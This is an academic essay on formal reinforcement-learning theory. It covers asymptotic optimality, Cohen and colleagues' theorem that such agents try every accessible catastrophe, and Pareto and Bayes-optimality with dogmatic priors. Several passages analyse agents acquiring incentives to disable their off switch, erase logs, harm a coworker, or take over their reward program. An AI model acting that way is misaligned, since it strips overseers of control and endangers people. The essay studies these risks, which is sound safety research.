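In an ergodic environment, an agent can recover from any mistake. An agent that keeps learning will return to the same situations, and with a long enough horizon its current state matters little. Comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state therefore gives much the same result as comparing it with the best policy from the start. Leike notes that when researchers say that Q-learning converges, they usually mean that it is asymptotically optimal, and the phrase is not misleading in the settings where they prove this.

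Benchmarks often have no traps. An Atari game starts again after every loss, so, in Leike's words, "there can be no bad mistakes that make recovery impossible". But a robot that drives off a cliff may not get another attempt. Leike adds that current algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them, whereas an agent in the real world has to avoid some mistakes without having made them first.

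Cohen and colleagues argue that much of the field assumes this problem does not arise, and that this assumption is unusually risky. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has some other distribution, but an algorithm designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically when one is irreversible.

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem on interrupting Q-learning also assumes that mistakes are reversible. Their theorem for general environments drops this assumption, so a robot that wrecks itself during a period of random exploration still counts as weakly safely interruptible.

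### An incentive that the definition misses

If asymptotic optimality defines incentives, an agent has an incentive to do whatever an asymptotically optimal agent must do in the limit. In the original button environment, where the agent can only work or press the button, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, so there is nothing the agent must do. If it presses, the gap between its value and the optimal value is zero from then on. If it never presses, the probability that it will press later must approach zero over time, and so must the gap. Even an agent that decides whether to press by tossing a coin at every step satisfies the definition, since it will almost certainly be in the trap within a few steps.

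If pressing the button instead gives a reward of 0.6, as does every later step, the agent no longer has any reason to avoid it, and every policy is still asymptotically optimal. Under the asymptotic-optimality reading, the agent therefore has no incentive to avoid the button in either case, even though in the first case a single press loses it most of its future reward. The optimal-policy reading distinguishes the two cases, because every policy that is optimal from the start avoids the harmful button, while some optimal policies press the harmless one.

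The earlier bound on how often an agent takes an action that lowers value does not rule out the agent getting trapped. Pressing the harmful button lowers value by 0.5, so an agent that is still at work and has a gap of 0.01 will press it with a probability of at most 2%. But the bound is weak while the gap is large, and a single early press is enough to trap the agent.

Defining incentives by sublinear regret instead gives the right answer in the button environment, where an agent with sublinear regret must have zero probability of ever pressing the button. But the definition fails for a class that contains both of Hutter's environments. No agent has sublinear regret in that class, so any claim about what such an agent must do is trivially true. Under this definition, an agent would have an incentive to choose α and also an incentive to choose β.

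A defender of the asymptotic-optimality reading can reasonably reply that it was only ever plausible where mistakes can be undone. Recoverable environments exclude traps like the button. In these environments, and with a suitable discount function, Leike's theorem guarantees that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its average loss per step, compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start, shrinks to zero.

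But restricting the class makes the argument from asymptotic optimality to incentives harder to support. The argument assumes that the true environment belongs to the class, which was a fairly safe assumption when the class contained all computable environments. With the smaller class, it has to be shown that the agent's actual environment is recoverable, but Leike describes the real world as full of potentially fatal mistakes.

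The restriction also excludes some of the questions that safety researchers most want to answer. If a supervisor can switch an agent off permanently, and the agent receives no reward afterward, its environment is not recoverable unless the reward it could have earned by staying on also approaches zero. So the restricted definition doesn't determine whether an agent has an incentive to avoid permanent shutdown.

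Finally, recoverability depends only on the agent's own reward. In the earlier factory example, the agent can dump waste in the river at one step and earn the full reward for treating it at the next. The environment is therefore recoverable even if the fish are permanently lost, because the agent can still earn as much reward as before.

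## Why an asymptotically optimal agent must try even what may destroy it

In the button environment, an asymptotically optimal agent may press the button or leave it alone, but it has to press if the class contains just one more environment.

In the original environment, or trap environment, working gives a reward of 0.6, while pressing gives 0.1 at that step and every later one. In the prize environment, working also gives 0.6, but pressing gives 1 at that step and every later one. The two environments are identical until the agent presses.

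An agent that never presses in the prize environment has a value of 0.6, while the best policy has a value of 1. The gap stays at 0.4, so the agent fails even the weak definition. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore eventually press with probability 1. But its policy depends only on the history, which is the same in both environments until it presses, so it also presses in the trap environment with probability 1 and gets 0.1 per step from then on.

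The agent can delay the press, but its probability of pressing can't shrink too quickly. If it presses with probability 1/t at each step t from step 2 onward, the probability that it is still working after step n is 1/n, which goes to zero, so the agent qualifies. If it presses with probability 1/t² instead, the probability that it is still working never falls below 1/2. In half of all runs it never presses, and in the prize environment those runs violate the definition.

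A Bayesian agent that gives the prize environment probability p presses only if p is above 5/9, because it expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 from pressing and 0.6 from working. Working does not change p, because it gives the same reward in both environments. With p = 0.01, pressing is worth 0.109, so the Bayesian agent works forever, but an asymptotically optimal agent with the same information still has to press.

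Leike pointed out in 2016 that asymptotic optimality requires an agent to investigate every trap, since any of them could hide a large reward. Cohen and colleagues later formalized this remark as a theorem.

### Contexts, events and the No Heaven assumption

The theorem concerns the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute. A delivery robot working near a staircase can illustrate the theorem's terms.

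A *context* is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the robot's camera showing the top of the stairs. A context is *decidable* if a program can always determine whether a history belongs to it. An *event* is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the robot breaks at some point.

An event is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognizable opportunity to cause it keeps coming back. Formally, there must be a decidable context that occurs infinitely often, a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that, each time the context occurs, following the policy for k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. If the robot keeps passing the stairs, and driving forward for three steps would break it half the time, then breaking is accessible infinitely often, with k = 3 and ε = 1/2. Cohen and colleagues say that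 an event *becomes inaccessible* if it is not accessible infinitely often.

Their theorems also need the *No Heaven* assumption, which excludes near-maximal rewards forever. The agent's value in the true environment μ must satisfy

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

so in each run it eventually stays below some level that is itself below 1. The agent may still get the maximal reward infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth has a value that peaks at about 0.94, so it satisfies the assumption.

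### The "try everything" lemma

The lemma applies to any computable deterministic policy b, any decidable context C and any number of steps m. If C occurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow b for m consecutive steps from C infinitely often. So as long as the robot keeps passing the stairs, it will keep driving toward them for three steps at a time. If C contains every history, the agent will try every finite sequence of actions. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, call this a fundamental problem with general environments.

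The proof repeats the button argument for every possible number of attempts. For each n, let ν_n be an environment that behaves like μ until the agent has followed b for m steps from C a total of n times. After that, every reward is 1, which Cohen and colleagues call going to heaven. A program can compute ν_n because it can compute μ and b and recognize C. So ν_n belongs to the class, and the agent must be strongly optimal in ν_n too.

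Start with m = 1, and suppose there is a positive probability that C occurs infinitely often but the agent tries b exactly n − 1 times. A contradiction follows in four steps:

1. In these runs ν_n never departs from μ, so the runs are equally likely in both environments.
2. After the agent's last attempt, C still occurs infinitely often, and each time one more attempt would lead to heaven in ν_n. The optimal value in ν_n at those moments is 1.
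3. The agent's own value in ν_n stays below some level under 1. No Heaven guarantees this in μ, and the agent's values in μ and ν_n can differ only because it might still try b again. In runs where it never does, the probability that it will goes to zero.
4. So in ν_n the gap exceeds some fixed positive amount infinitely often, with positive probability. This contradicts strong optimality.

The probability of exactly n − 1 attempts is therefore zero for every n, and so is the probability that the agent makes only finitely many attempts. (Cohen and colleagues leave out the second half of step 3, which the proof needs if the agent chooses at random.)

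The result extends to longer behaviors one step at a time. The robot drives one step toward the stairs infinitely often. If it then took a second step only n − 1 times, it would be one action away from heaven in the matching ν_n infinitely often, and the same argument rules this out. Repeating the argument extends the result to any fixed number of steps.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

By Theorem 1, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and No Heaven holds, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Suppose an event stays accessible. By the lemma, the agent infinitely often follows the policy that could cause it. Each attempt has a probability of at least ε of causing the event, so the probability that N separate attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)^N. If each fall has a 1% chance of breaking the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 falls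 and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

The histories in which the first steps have just gone badly also form a context. If a program can recognize that context and it keeps recurring, the lemma applies there too, so the agent sometimes carries on instead of turning back.

The paper's title refers to the agent's destruction, which Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, but they worry that any simple definition could fail, for example if the agent has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine. For skeptics, they suggest counting the agent as destroyed in every history where a particular person, if asked whether it seems to have been destroyed, would say yes with a probability above 0.9. The theorem covers even this definition, because it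 doesn't require that a program be able to recognize the event. If destruction instead becomes inaccessible, they call the agent *incapacitated*, since it could no longer destroy itself even if it tried.

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for weakly optimal agents. It replaces contexts that occur infinitely often with contexts that occur *regularly*, meaning that the share of steps on which they occur stays above some positive number in the long run. Every event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. This conclusion is weaker because a weakly optimal agent can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. Suppose the button works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never presses it in the prize environment has a noticeable gap only shortly before each opportunity, and its average gap over the first million steps is below 0.0001. A weakly optimal agent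 can therefore go forever without pressing this button, but a strongly optimal one has to press it.

Cohen and colleagues apply Theorem 2 to Thompson sampling, which they describe as weakly optimal, although *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves only convergence in mean. Their conclusion still holds. If the agent ignored a regular opportunity in some fraction of runs, the gap in the matching ν_n would recur on a fixed share of steps in those runs, so the expected gap could not go to zero.

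Theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in environments without traps will fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement and still leads the agent into traps.

### How endless exploration fits with strong optimality

The lemma seems to conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's claim that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring. For deterministic agents with geometric discounting, it does, which gives another proof that none of them is strongly optimal. In the earlier environment where "up" gives 1/2 and "down" gives nothing, no policy has a value above 1/2, so No Heaven holds. By the lemma, a strongly optimal agent plays "down" infinitely often. If the agent is deterministic and γ = 0.9, each time it does so it is certain to lose 1/2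 on a step that carries a tenth of the weight. Its value is then at least 0.05 below the optimal value infinitely often, so it is not strongly optimal.

An agent that chooses at random can satisfy both requirements, as Inq does, because its probability of exploring can go to zero even though it never stops exploring.

The gap can then be tiny even when disaster is practically certain. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent in the trap environment presses with probability 1/t at step t. If it is still working at step 1,000, its value gap is about 0.005, which makes it nearly optimal, but its chance of still working at step one million is only 1 in 1,000. Almost all of this risk lies beyond the agent's effective horizon, so it barely affects the gap.

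### How much No Heaven excludes

Whether the No Heaven assumption holds depends partly on the highest reward the class of environments allows. If the true environment never gives a reward above 0.9 but the class includes environments that give 1, the assumption holds automatically. A designer could make the assumption fail by giving the agent rewards close to 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent designed to recognize this could stop exploring, which would basically amount to freezing its policy.

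The No Heaven assumption could also fail without the designer intending it. If an agent took over the program that computes its reward and set every future reward to 1, it would have reached heaven. Safety researchers worry about this kind of agent, so the assumption is less harmless than it first appears.

The proof uses the No Heaven assumption only in runs where the agent has stopped trying something, so without the assumption it still works for any run in which the agent's value stays below some level under 1. Each event then has three possible outcomes instead of two: it happens, it becomes inaccessible, or the agent's value gets arbitrarily close to the maximum infinitely often. An agent earning less than the maximum therefore cannot stop exploring just because a heaven exists somewhere.

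Cohen and colleagues also claim that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not heaven is accessible. They don't prove this, but for Inq it follows from a lemma in the 2019 paper that introduced Inq. By that lemma, Inq's predictions about every plan of a fixed length become accurate with probability 1, however much reward it is already getting. If Inq stopped trying something, it could not tell the true environment from one where the next attempt has a different result, and its predictions could not be accurate in both. Similar reasoning applies to BayesExp, which also aims for accurate beliefs about all sequences of actions. The claim is less obvious for Thompson sampling, which explores only when more reward is available elsewhere in the environment it has drawn. An agent that already gets the maximum reward may rarely draw such an environment.

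Agents published since then also try what may destroy them. AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, takes random actions at a constant rate forever. With two actions and an exploration rate of one step in a thousand, it has at least a 1 in 8 billion chance of following any given three-step sequence each time a context occurs. If the context recurs forever, AIQI almost surely follows the sequence infinitely often, whether or not there is a heaven.

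Allowing a small permanent gap doesn't by itself remove the need to press. In the prize environment, never pressing leaves the agent's value 0.4 below optimal, so any agent whose guarantee permits a gap of less than 0.4 there must still press. The proof of the lemma also works for an agent with a permitted gap of ε, as long as its value in the true environment eventually stays below some level under 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, this covers an agent whose value never exceeds 0.8.

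Cohen and colleagues also tested approximate versions of Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and the same chance of containing a dispenser that usually gave 1. The agents began with equal credence in an empty cell, a wall, a dispenser and a trap, so they accounted for the danger from the start. Cohen and colleagues report that the agents still explored until they fell into the traps. The published results average 20 simulations from one random seed, and the researchers say that several other seeds gave similar results. The experiment is not much of a test of the theorem itself, because the approximate agents plan only six steps ahead and consider only grids. But it does show that the danger can arise in a simple environment and in finite time.

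### Whether an inaccessible event always means incapacity

The word "incapacitated" suggests that the agent has lost something. Cohen and colleagues concede in a footnote that it does not suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself. They argue that it does suit an advanced agent in the real world, because such an agent could be unable to reach a state of destruction only if it had lost a huge amount of capacity. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity to destroy himself.

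This is plausible for an agent with a body and broad access to the world, but the formal definition also covers milder cases. Cohen and colleagues mention that destruction could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons". Suppose engineers keep improving the delivery robot's padding, so that a fall breaks it half the time this year, a quarter of the time next year, and so on. If no other danger remains, the probability of breaking eventually falls below any fixed ε, so breaking becomes inaccessible even though the robot can still do everything it could do before. Destruction would also count as inaccessible if it required a sequence of actions that grew longer every year, since the definition requires a fixed number of steps.

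A designer can therefore satisfy the theorem without harming the agent, by making its destruction impossible before it starts exploring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that she might break an arm but not her neck, until she can judge for herself what is too dangerous to try. Gates across a warehouse's stairs serve the same purpose.

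But this works only for dangers the designer knows about, and the theorem applies to every event separately. A robot that cannot break itself may still be able to erase its logs, disable its off switch or injure a coworker. Each of these either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible. So "destroyed or incapacitated" is a fair summary for an agent that starts with wide powers and keeps them, but the theorem's own wording is more accurate for other agents.

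### Whether a narrower class helps

The environment ν_n seems absurd. It behaves normally through, say, a thousand falls down the stairs, then gives the maximum reward forever after one more. A reasonable agent should give this almost no credence. If describing the change takes 40 extra bits, a prior that favors simplicity gives ν_n about a trillionth of the weight of the true environment.

Asymptotic optimality, however, requires success in every environment in the class regardless of its weight, even one with a trillionth of the weight of a likely one. To avoid the lemma's conclusion, one would have to exclude such environments from the class altogether.

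A narrower class of environments does not necessarily keep the agent out of the trap. The button example needs only two environments, each a Markov decision process with two states. Even a tiny, computable class can force the agent into the trap if it contains a trap and a prize that look the same until the agent acts. If the rules never change, the agent has to press only once to learn which environment it is in, but that press is enough to trap it.

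Removing one environment from each such pair helps. If the class contains no traps, the agent can try everything and still recover. This is the usual assumption that every state is reachable from every other. Alternatively, the class could contain no prizes behind dangerous-looking actions. For example, a designer might include only environments where traps have red buttons and prizes have green ones, so the agent never needs to press a red button. But this relies on the designer being right about the colors. If a red button does lead to a prize, the true environment is outside the class and the guarantee no longer applies.

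Algorithms that learn safety limits without outside help make similar assumptions. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), two recent algorithms of this kind assume that the agent knows a safe policy from the start, can observe the safety costs, and is periodically reset. Resets make even the trap environment harmless, since the agent loses at most the reward until the next reset. On the paper's interpretation, the algorithms' guarantees imply only that the *average* chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero. The agent that presses the button with probability 1/t also meets that standard, even though it is certain to press eventually.

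Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that an agent in fully general environments cannot guarantee safety without external guidance. One option is to have a trusted mentor do the exploring, as with Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee, which has a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality.

### An incentive to do everything

With both button environments in the class, an asymptotically optimal agent must press, so on the asymptotic-optimality reading it has an incentive to press. The optimal-policy reading gives different answers, which depend on whether the diagram contains the true rewards or the agent's beliefs about them:

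| Reading | In the trap environment | In the prize environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, true rewards | Incentive to avoid the button | Incentive to press |
| Optimal policy, agent's beliefs | Incentive to press only if p is above 5/9 | Incentive to press only if p is above 5/9 |
| Asymptotic optimality | Incentive to press | Incentive to press |

The asymptotic-optimality reading gives the same answer whatever the facts or the agent's evidence, unlike the optimal-policy answers, which vary with one or the other. Suppose the agent has watched a thousand identical agents press the button and get stuck with a reward of 0.1. A Bayesian would normally take this as strong evidence against pressing. But the class of all computable environments still includes one where the button traps the thousand others and rewards this agent. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent therefore has to press,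 so on this reading it has an incentive to press.

In that class, and assuming No Heaven, the strong version of the reading implies that the agent has an incentive to attempt every catastrophe that stays accessible. It has an incentive both to disable its off switch and to switch itself off. If doing one makes the other impossible, the agent need not do both, but it cannot leave both available forever. It also has an incentive to try every harmless action, so knowing that it has an incentive to do X tells us almost nothing about X.

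A defender of the reading could count as incentivized only what the agent must do on more than a vanishing share of steps. Pressing the button takes a single step, so the agent would have no incentive to press it. This restriction works well for actions the agent can undo. In the factory example, the agent would have an incentive to treat its waste and none to dump it, even though it keeps dumping some forever.

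The restriction does not work for traps. An asymptotically optimal agent in the trap environment almost surely presses the button at some point, and after that every policy is optimal. It therefore has no incentive either to press the button or to keep working. The restricted definition does not account for the one action that determines nearly all of the agent's future reward.

The agent has to press because asymptotic optimality must hold in every environment in the class. This is so even if the agent expects no benefit from pressing and, by its own estimate, is almost certain to lose five-sixths of its reward. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous, but he did not jump. Asymptotic optimality in a general class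 would have required him to try, as long as he kept having the opportunity, but it would be odd to say that this gave him an incentive to jump. A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI may also decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable in light of their theorem.

The asymptotic-optimality reading therefore describes what an agent must do to meet the criterion, and an agent can do this without having any reason of its own to. The reading is still useful for choosing a design, because anyone who builds an agent to be asymptotically optimal in a class with hidden prizes and traps should expect it to enter the traps, whatever it believes about them. No computer can run an agent that meets the criterion for all computable environments, but a very simple program that works for nine steps and presses at the tenth can meet it for the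 two buttons.

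## Pareto optimality and Bayes-optimality as weaker criteria

An asymptotically optimal agent has to enter traps because it must succeed in every environment in its class, however unlikely. Pareto optimality is a much weaker criterion. A policy π is Pareto optimal in a class if no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. Value is measured from the first step rather than in the limit, so the full loss from entering a trap counts against the agent.

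Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI's prior gives every environment a positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher average over the prior than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI has the highest average by definition.

In a small class, the criterion gives sensible results. Suppose the class contains only the trap and prize environments, and the agent can also rest for a reward of 0. Working gives 0.6 in both environments, so always working beats always resting, and resting is not Pareto optimal. The criterion does not determine whether the agent should press the button, since working is better in the trap environment and pressing is better in the prize environment. If Pareto optimality defined incentives, the agent would have an incentive not to rest, but none for or against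 pressing the button.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments (Theorem 18 of their paper), so the criterion rules out no policies in such a class.

Let π be any policy, for example one that rests forever, and suppose that a challenger does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Let k be the first step at which this happens. We can now build an environment that favors π:

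1. Before step k, it produces the observations and rewards in that history.
2. If the agent takes π's action at step k, every reward from then on is 1.
3. If the agent takes any other action at step k, every reward from then on is 0.

Both policies receive the same rewards before step k, so the difference in value comes entirely from the later ones:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}.$$

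With γ = 0.9 and a first difference at step 3, this is 0.9² = 0.81. The challenger does much worse than π in this environment, so it does not Pareto dominate π. The same construction rules out every other challenger, including AIXI. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because π outperforms a challenger in each one.

The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it has to store only one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many states, roughly one for each step before k plus one for each of the two outcomes. Restricting the class to finite-state environments therefore changes nothing, as long as the class still includes environments whose state the agent can't fully observe.

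Leike extends the theorem to policies that choose at random. The environment then rewards an action that π takes with a higher probability than the challenger does. If π takes it 60% of the time at step 3 and the challenger 50%, and both are certain to reach that point, the difference in value is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. (The environment also has to check the agent's earlier actions, which Leike's definition omits. Otherwise an opposite difference after some other history could cancel this one.)

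Pareto optimality therefore cannot support any claim about incentives. If we say that an agent has an incentive to do something only when every Pareto optimal policy does it, then the agent has no incentive to do anything it could avoid, and if we require only one such policy to do it, then the agent has an incentive to do everything it can.

### Weighting the environments

Buddy environments are effective because Pareto optimality allows a loss in one far-fetched environment to cancel gains in all the others. Balanced Pareto optimality, which Hutter also introduced, weights the gains and losses by a prior w. A policy π satisfies it if, for every other policy π̃,

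$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\big[V^{\pi}_{\nu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\big]\ge 0.$$

Under Bayes-optimality, a buddy environment with a weight of one trillionth contributes less than a trillionth to the sum, so it can rarely make a bad policy optimal.

The sum equals the difference between the two policies' values in the mixture of all the environments. A policy is therefore balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest expected value under the prior, and AIXI has this property by construction. In the example with the two buttons, the agent presses only if it gives the prize environment a probability above 5/9.

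The same average also serves as a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter described intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

with a prior that favors simple environments. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. A twin of AIXI that minimizes expected reward has the lowest. No policy can score 0 or 1, because some environments give a reward of 1 forever and others 0 forever, whatever the agent does.

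Balanced Pareto optimality concerns value from the start, while Bayes-optimality in Leike's sense requires the highest expected value after every history. The two differ only for histories that the policy never produces, such as those that follow an action it never takes. Both rule out a robot that would respond badly, by its own standards, to the fire alarm that never rings, whereas asymptotic optimality does not. The prior gives some weight to environments where the alarm rings, so the bad response lowers the robot's expected value at the start.

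With a fixed prior, Bayes-optimality excludes many policies. AIXI's supporters once thought the theory also determined the prior. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior open, but AIXI is "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

The word "essentially" is needed because the program lengths that set AIXI's weights depend on the choice of programming language, or more formally of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. This choice matters little for prediction, because switching languages changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, and so changes the total number of errors on a predictable sequence by a bounded amount. Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

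### The indifference prior

Their first example is a prior under which all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps and, in the simplest case, two actions.

In the modified language, every program starts with a string of m bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing the choice to the rest of the program; otherwise it passes the choice on unchanged. All strings have equal weight, so for every program in which working earns reward at step 7, there is an equally probable one in which pressing earns it instead.

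Each step has its own bit, so experience does not help the agent. An agent that has been rewarded for working six times in a row has learned about the first six bits but nothing about the seventh. Its expected reward is the same whatever it does, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, and its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This prior is artificial. Its shortest program has more than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

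### The dogmatic prior

A more troubling example makes the agent follow a particular policy. Take any computable deterministic policy π and any universal prior, meaning one that gives positive weight to every computable environment. Let ξ be the mixture that this prior produces. Now define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior combines this environment, with weight 1/2, and the original mixture, with weight ε/2. The result is still a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps some positive weight. (Weights may sum to less than 1 in this setting.)

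By Theorem 7, the agent's only optimal action is the one π recommends whenever the agent has followed π so far and expects more than ε from continuing. The proof compares two numbers:

- While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same things, so no observation can shift weight between them. The punishing environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε).
- Following π has an expected value above ε by assumption. Departing from it is worth 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the original mixture, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

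With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from π leads to a reward of 0 forever, and it values departing at no more than 0.0099. Suppose π rests for nine steps out of every ten and works on the tenth, for a reward of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the true value of π varies between about 0.036 and 0.092 over the cycle. With experience, the agent's forecasts of its own rewards approach these values, which are well above 0.01. If its early forecasts are also above 0.01, it keeps resting nine steps out of ten forever, even though working at every step would give a value of 0.6.

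The matching-pennies players described earlier, who never try to exploit each other's patterns, have dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter list other cases. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit problem, it can keep AIXI pulling any lever with a positive expected reward.

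A corollary covers policies with very low rewards. For any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior brings AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's in every environment. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, AIXI needs to imitate the policy for only 44 steps, since less than 1% of the discount weight falls after that. There are finitely many histories of that length, so one can set ε below the expected value after each of them. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the imitation can be exact, so every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for some universal prior, at least on the histories that policy produces.

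These results also undermine the intelligence measure. Some computable policies score almost as low as the policy that minimizes reward, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate one of them. AIXI then scores close to the minimum under the original prior, although it is still optimal under the dogmatic one.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to grade it. If the new prior puts 99.9% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that makes a different first choice scores at least 0.999. By a similar argument, a policy of doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest score. If intelligence is measured this way, a prediction about what any sufficiently intelligent agent would do also depends on a prior.

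### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Bayes-optimal agents can also neglect better options under ordinary priors. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and γ = 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting at step i, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

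There is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already pays at step 0. Trying it once at that point, and returning to action 0 if it fails, is worth

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875.$$

Never trying it is worth 0.5. Among plans with a single trial, it is better to wait until step 2, when the chance of success has risen to 3/8 and the plan is worth about 0.627. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore has to explore at some early point, though Cohen and colleagues do not work out the best policy.

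Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial is now worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

even if we assume that the agent gets the maximum reward from the start whenever action 1 pays at all. That is less than the certain 0.5. Action 0 teaches the agent nothing about action 1, so the calculation never changes and the agent never explores again. By the same formula, a single failure at step 9 would have been enough. If action 1 in fact starts paying at step 200, the agent forgoes half of the available reward at every step from then on.

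*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a similar outcome for agents who revise their causal models. If the environment is deterministic and the agent considers finitely many models, her behavior settles into a steady state in which her action is the best one given her beliefs and its results give her no new information. In an environment with chance events, she may instead alternate between actions forever.

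### Reasons relative to a prior

Bayes-optimality can define incentives directly. An agent then has an incentive to do X after a given history if every policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs does X. This definition applies the optimal-policy reading to a diagram that contains the agent's uncertainty instead of the true rewards.

Defining incentives by Bayes-optimality has advantages over defining them by asymptotic optimality. The definition applies from the first step, before the agent has learned anything, and it covers the step at which the agent might enter a trap. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the agent's calculations explain why it has an incentive to explore early on and an incentive to stop after the failure at step 100. The incentives are also consistent over time. Leike points out that, at least with the discounting used here, a Bayes-optimal agent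 does not change its plan for a history when it reaches that history.

Leike gives another example in which Bayesian incentives seem more reasonable than those of an asymptotically optimal agent. In one version, there are 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.95, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9 and no information about which lever is best, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first one forever and loses 5 units of reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries levers until it finds the best one, which takes about 50 bad pulls on average and loses about 50 units. Its long-run value is higher, but an agent that cares mainly about the next 22 steps has no reason to accept that loss.

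But all of these incentives depend on the prior. Suppose the agent in Cohen and colleagues' example starts out 95% sure, instead of 50%, that action 1 never gives any reward, while the environment, rewards and discount stay the same. Trying action 1 is then worth at most 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.4775, so the agent no longer has an incentive to explore and never tries it.

One could reply that an account of an agent's reasons should have this feature. Reasons in this sense explain why an agent acts as it does, and two agents with the same goal may act differently if their beliefs differ. Evidence such as the fate of the thousand agents that pressed the button also matters on the Bayesian reading, whereas it made no difference on the asymptotic-optimality reading. Even a dogmatic agent has an intelligible reason to keep resting, since it is almost certain that it would lose all its future reward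 if it did anything else.

This reply seems right but incomplete. It is easier to accept when evidence eventually corrects a bad prior, and for Bayesian agents the correction is only partial. As Leike notes, such an agent learns the value of the actions it takes but not necessarily of those it doesn't, so the dogmatic agent can correctly predict every reward it receives and still be wrong forever about the consequences of working. Evidence does overcome any prior over the Markov decision processes mentioned earlier, where every state stays reachable, but only if the effective horizon grows without limit. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can mislead the agent even in those processes.

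Nearly any computable behavior is optimal under some universal prior. So unless we specify the prior, Bayes-optimality rules out hardly more than Pareto optimality does, and we learn little from a claim that a Bayes-optimal agent has an incentive to do X.

### What the modeler has to know

The designer of an agent may know its prior because she wrote it, but anyone else has to infer it, and behavior is a poor guide. A robot that always works and never presses the button may think the prize is unlikely, or it may have a dogmatic prior in favor of working. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly shows that if the available policies are unrestricted, a policy is uniquely optimal in some environment exactly when it is deterministic. Any deterministic agent's behavior is therefore ideal for some environment, and an observer cannot infer a unique set of beliefs from that behavior.

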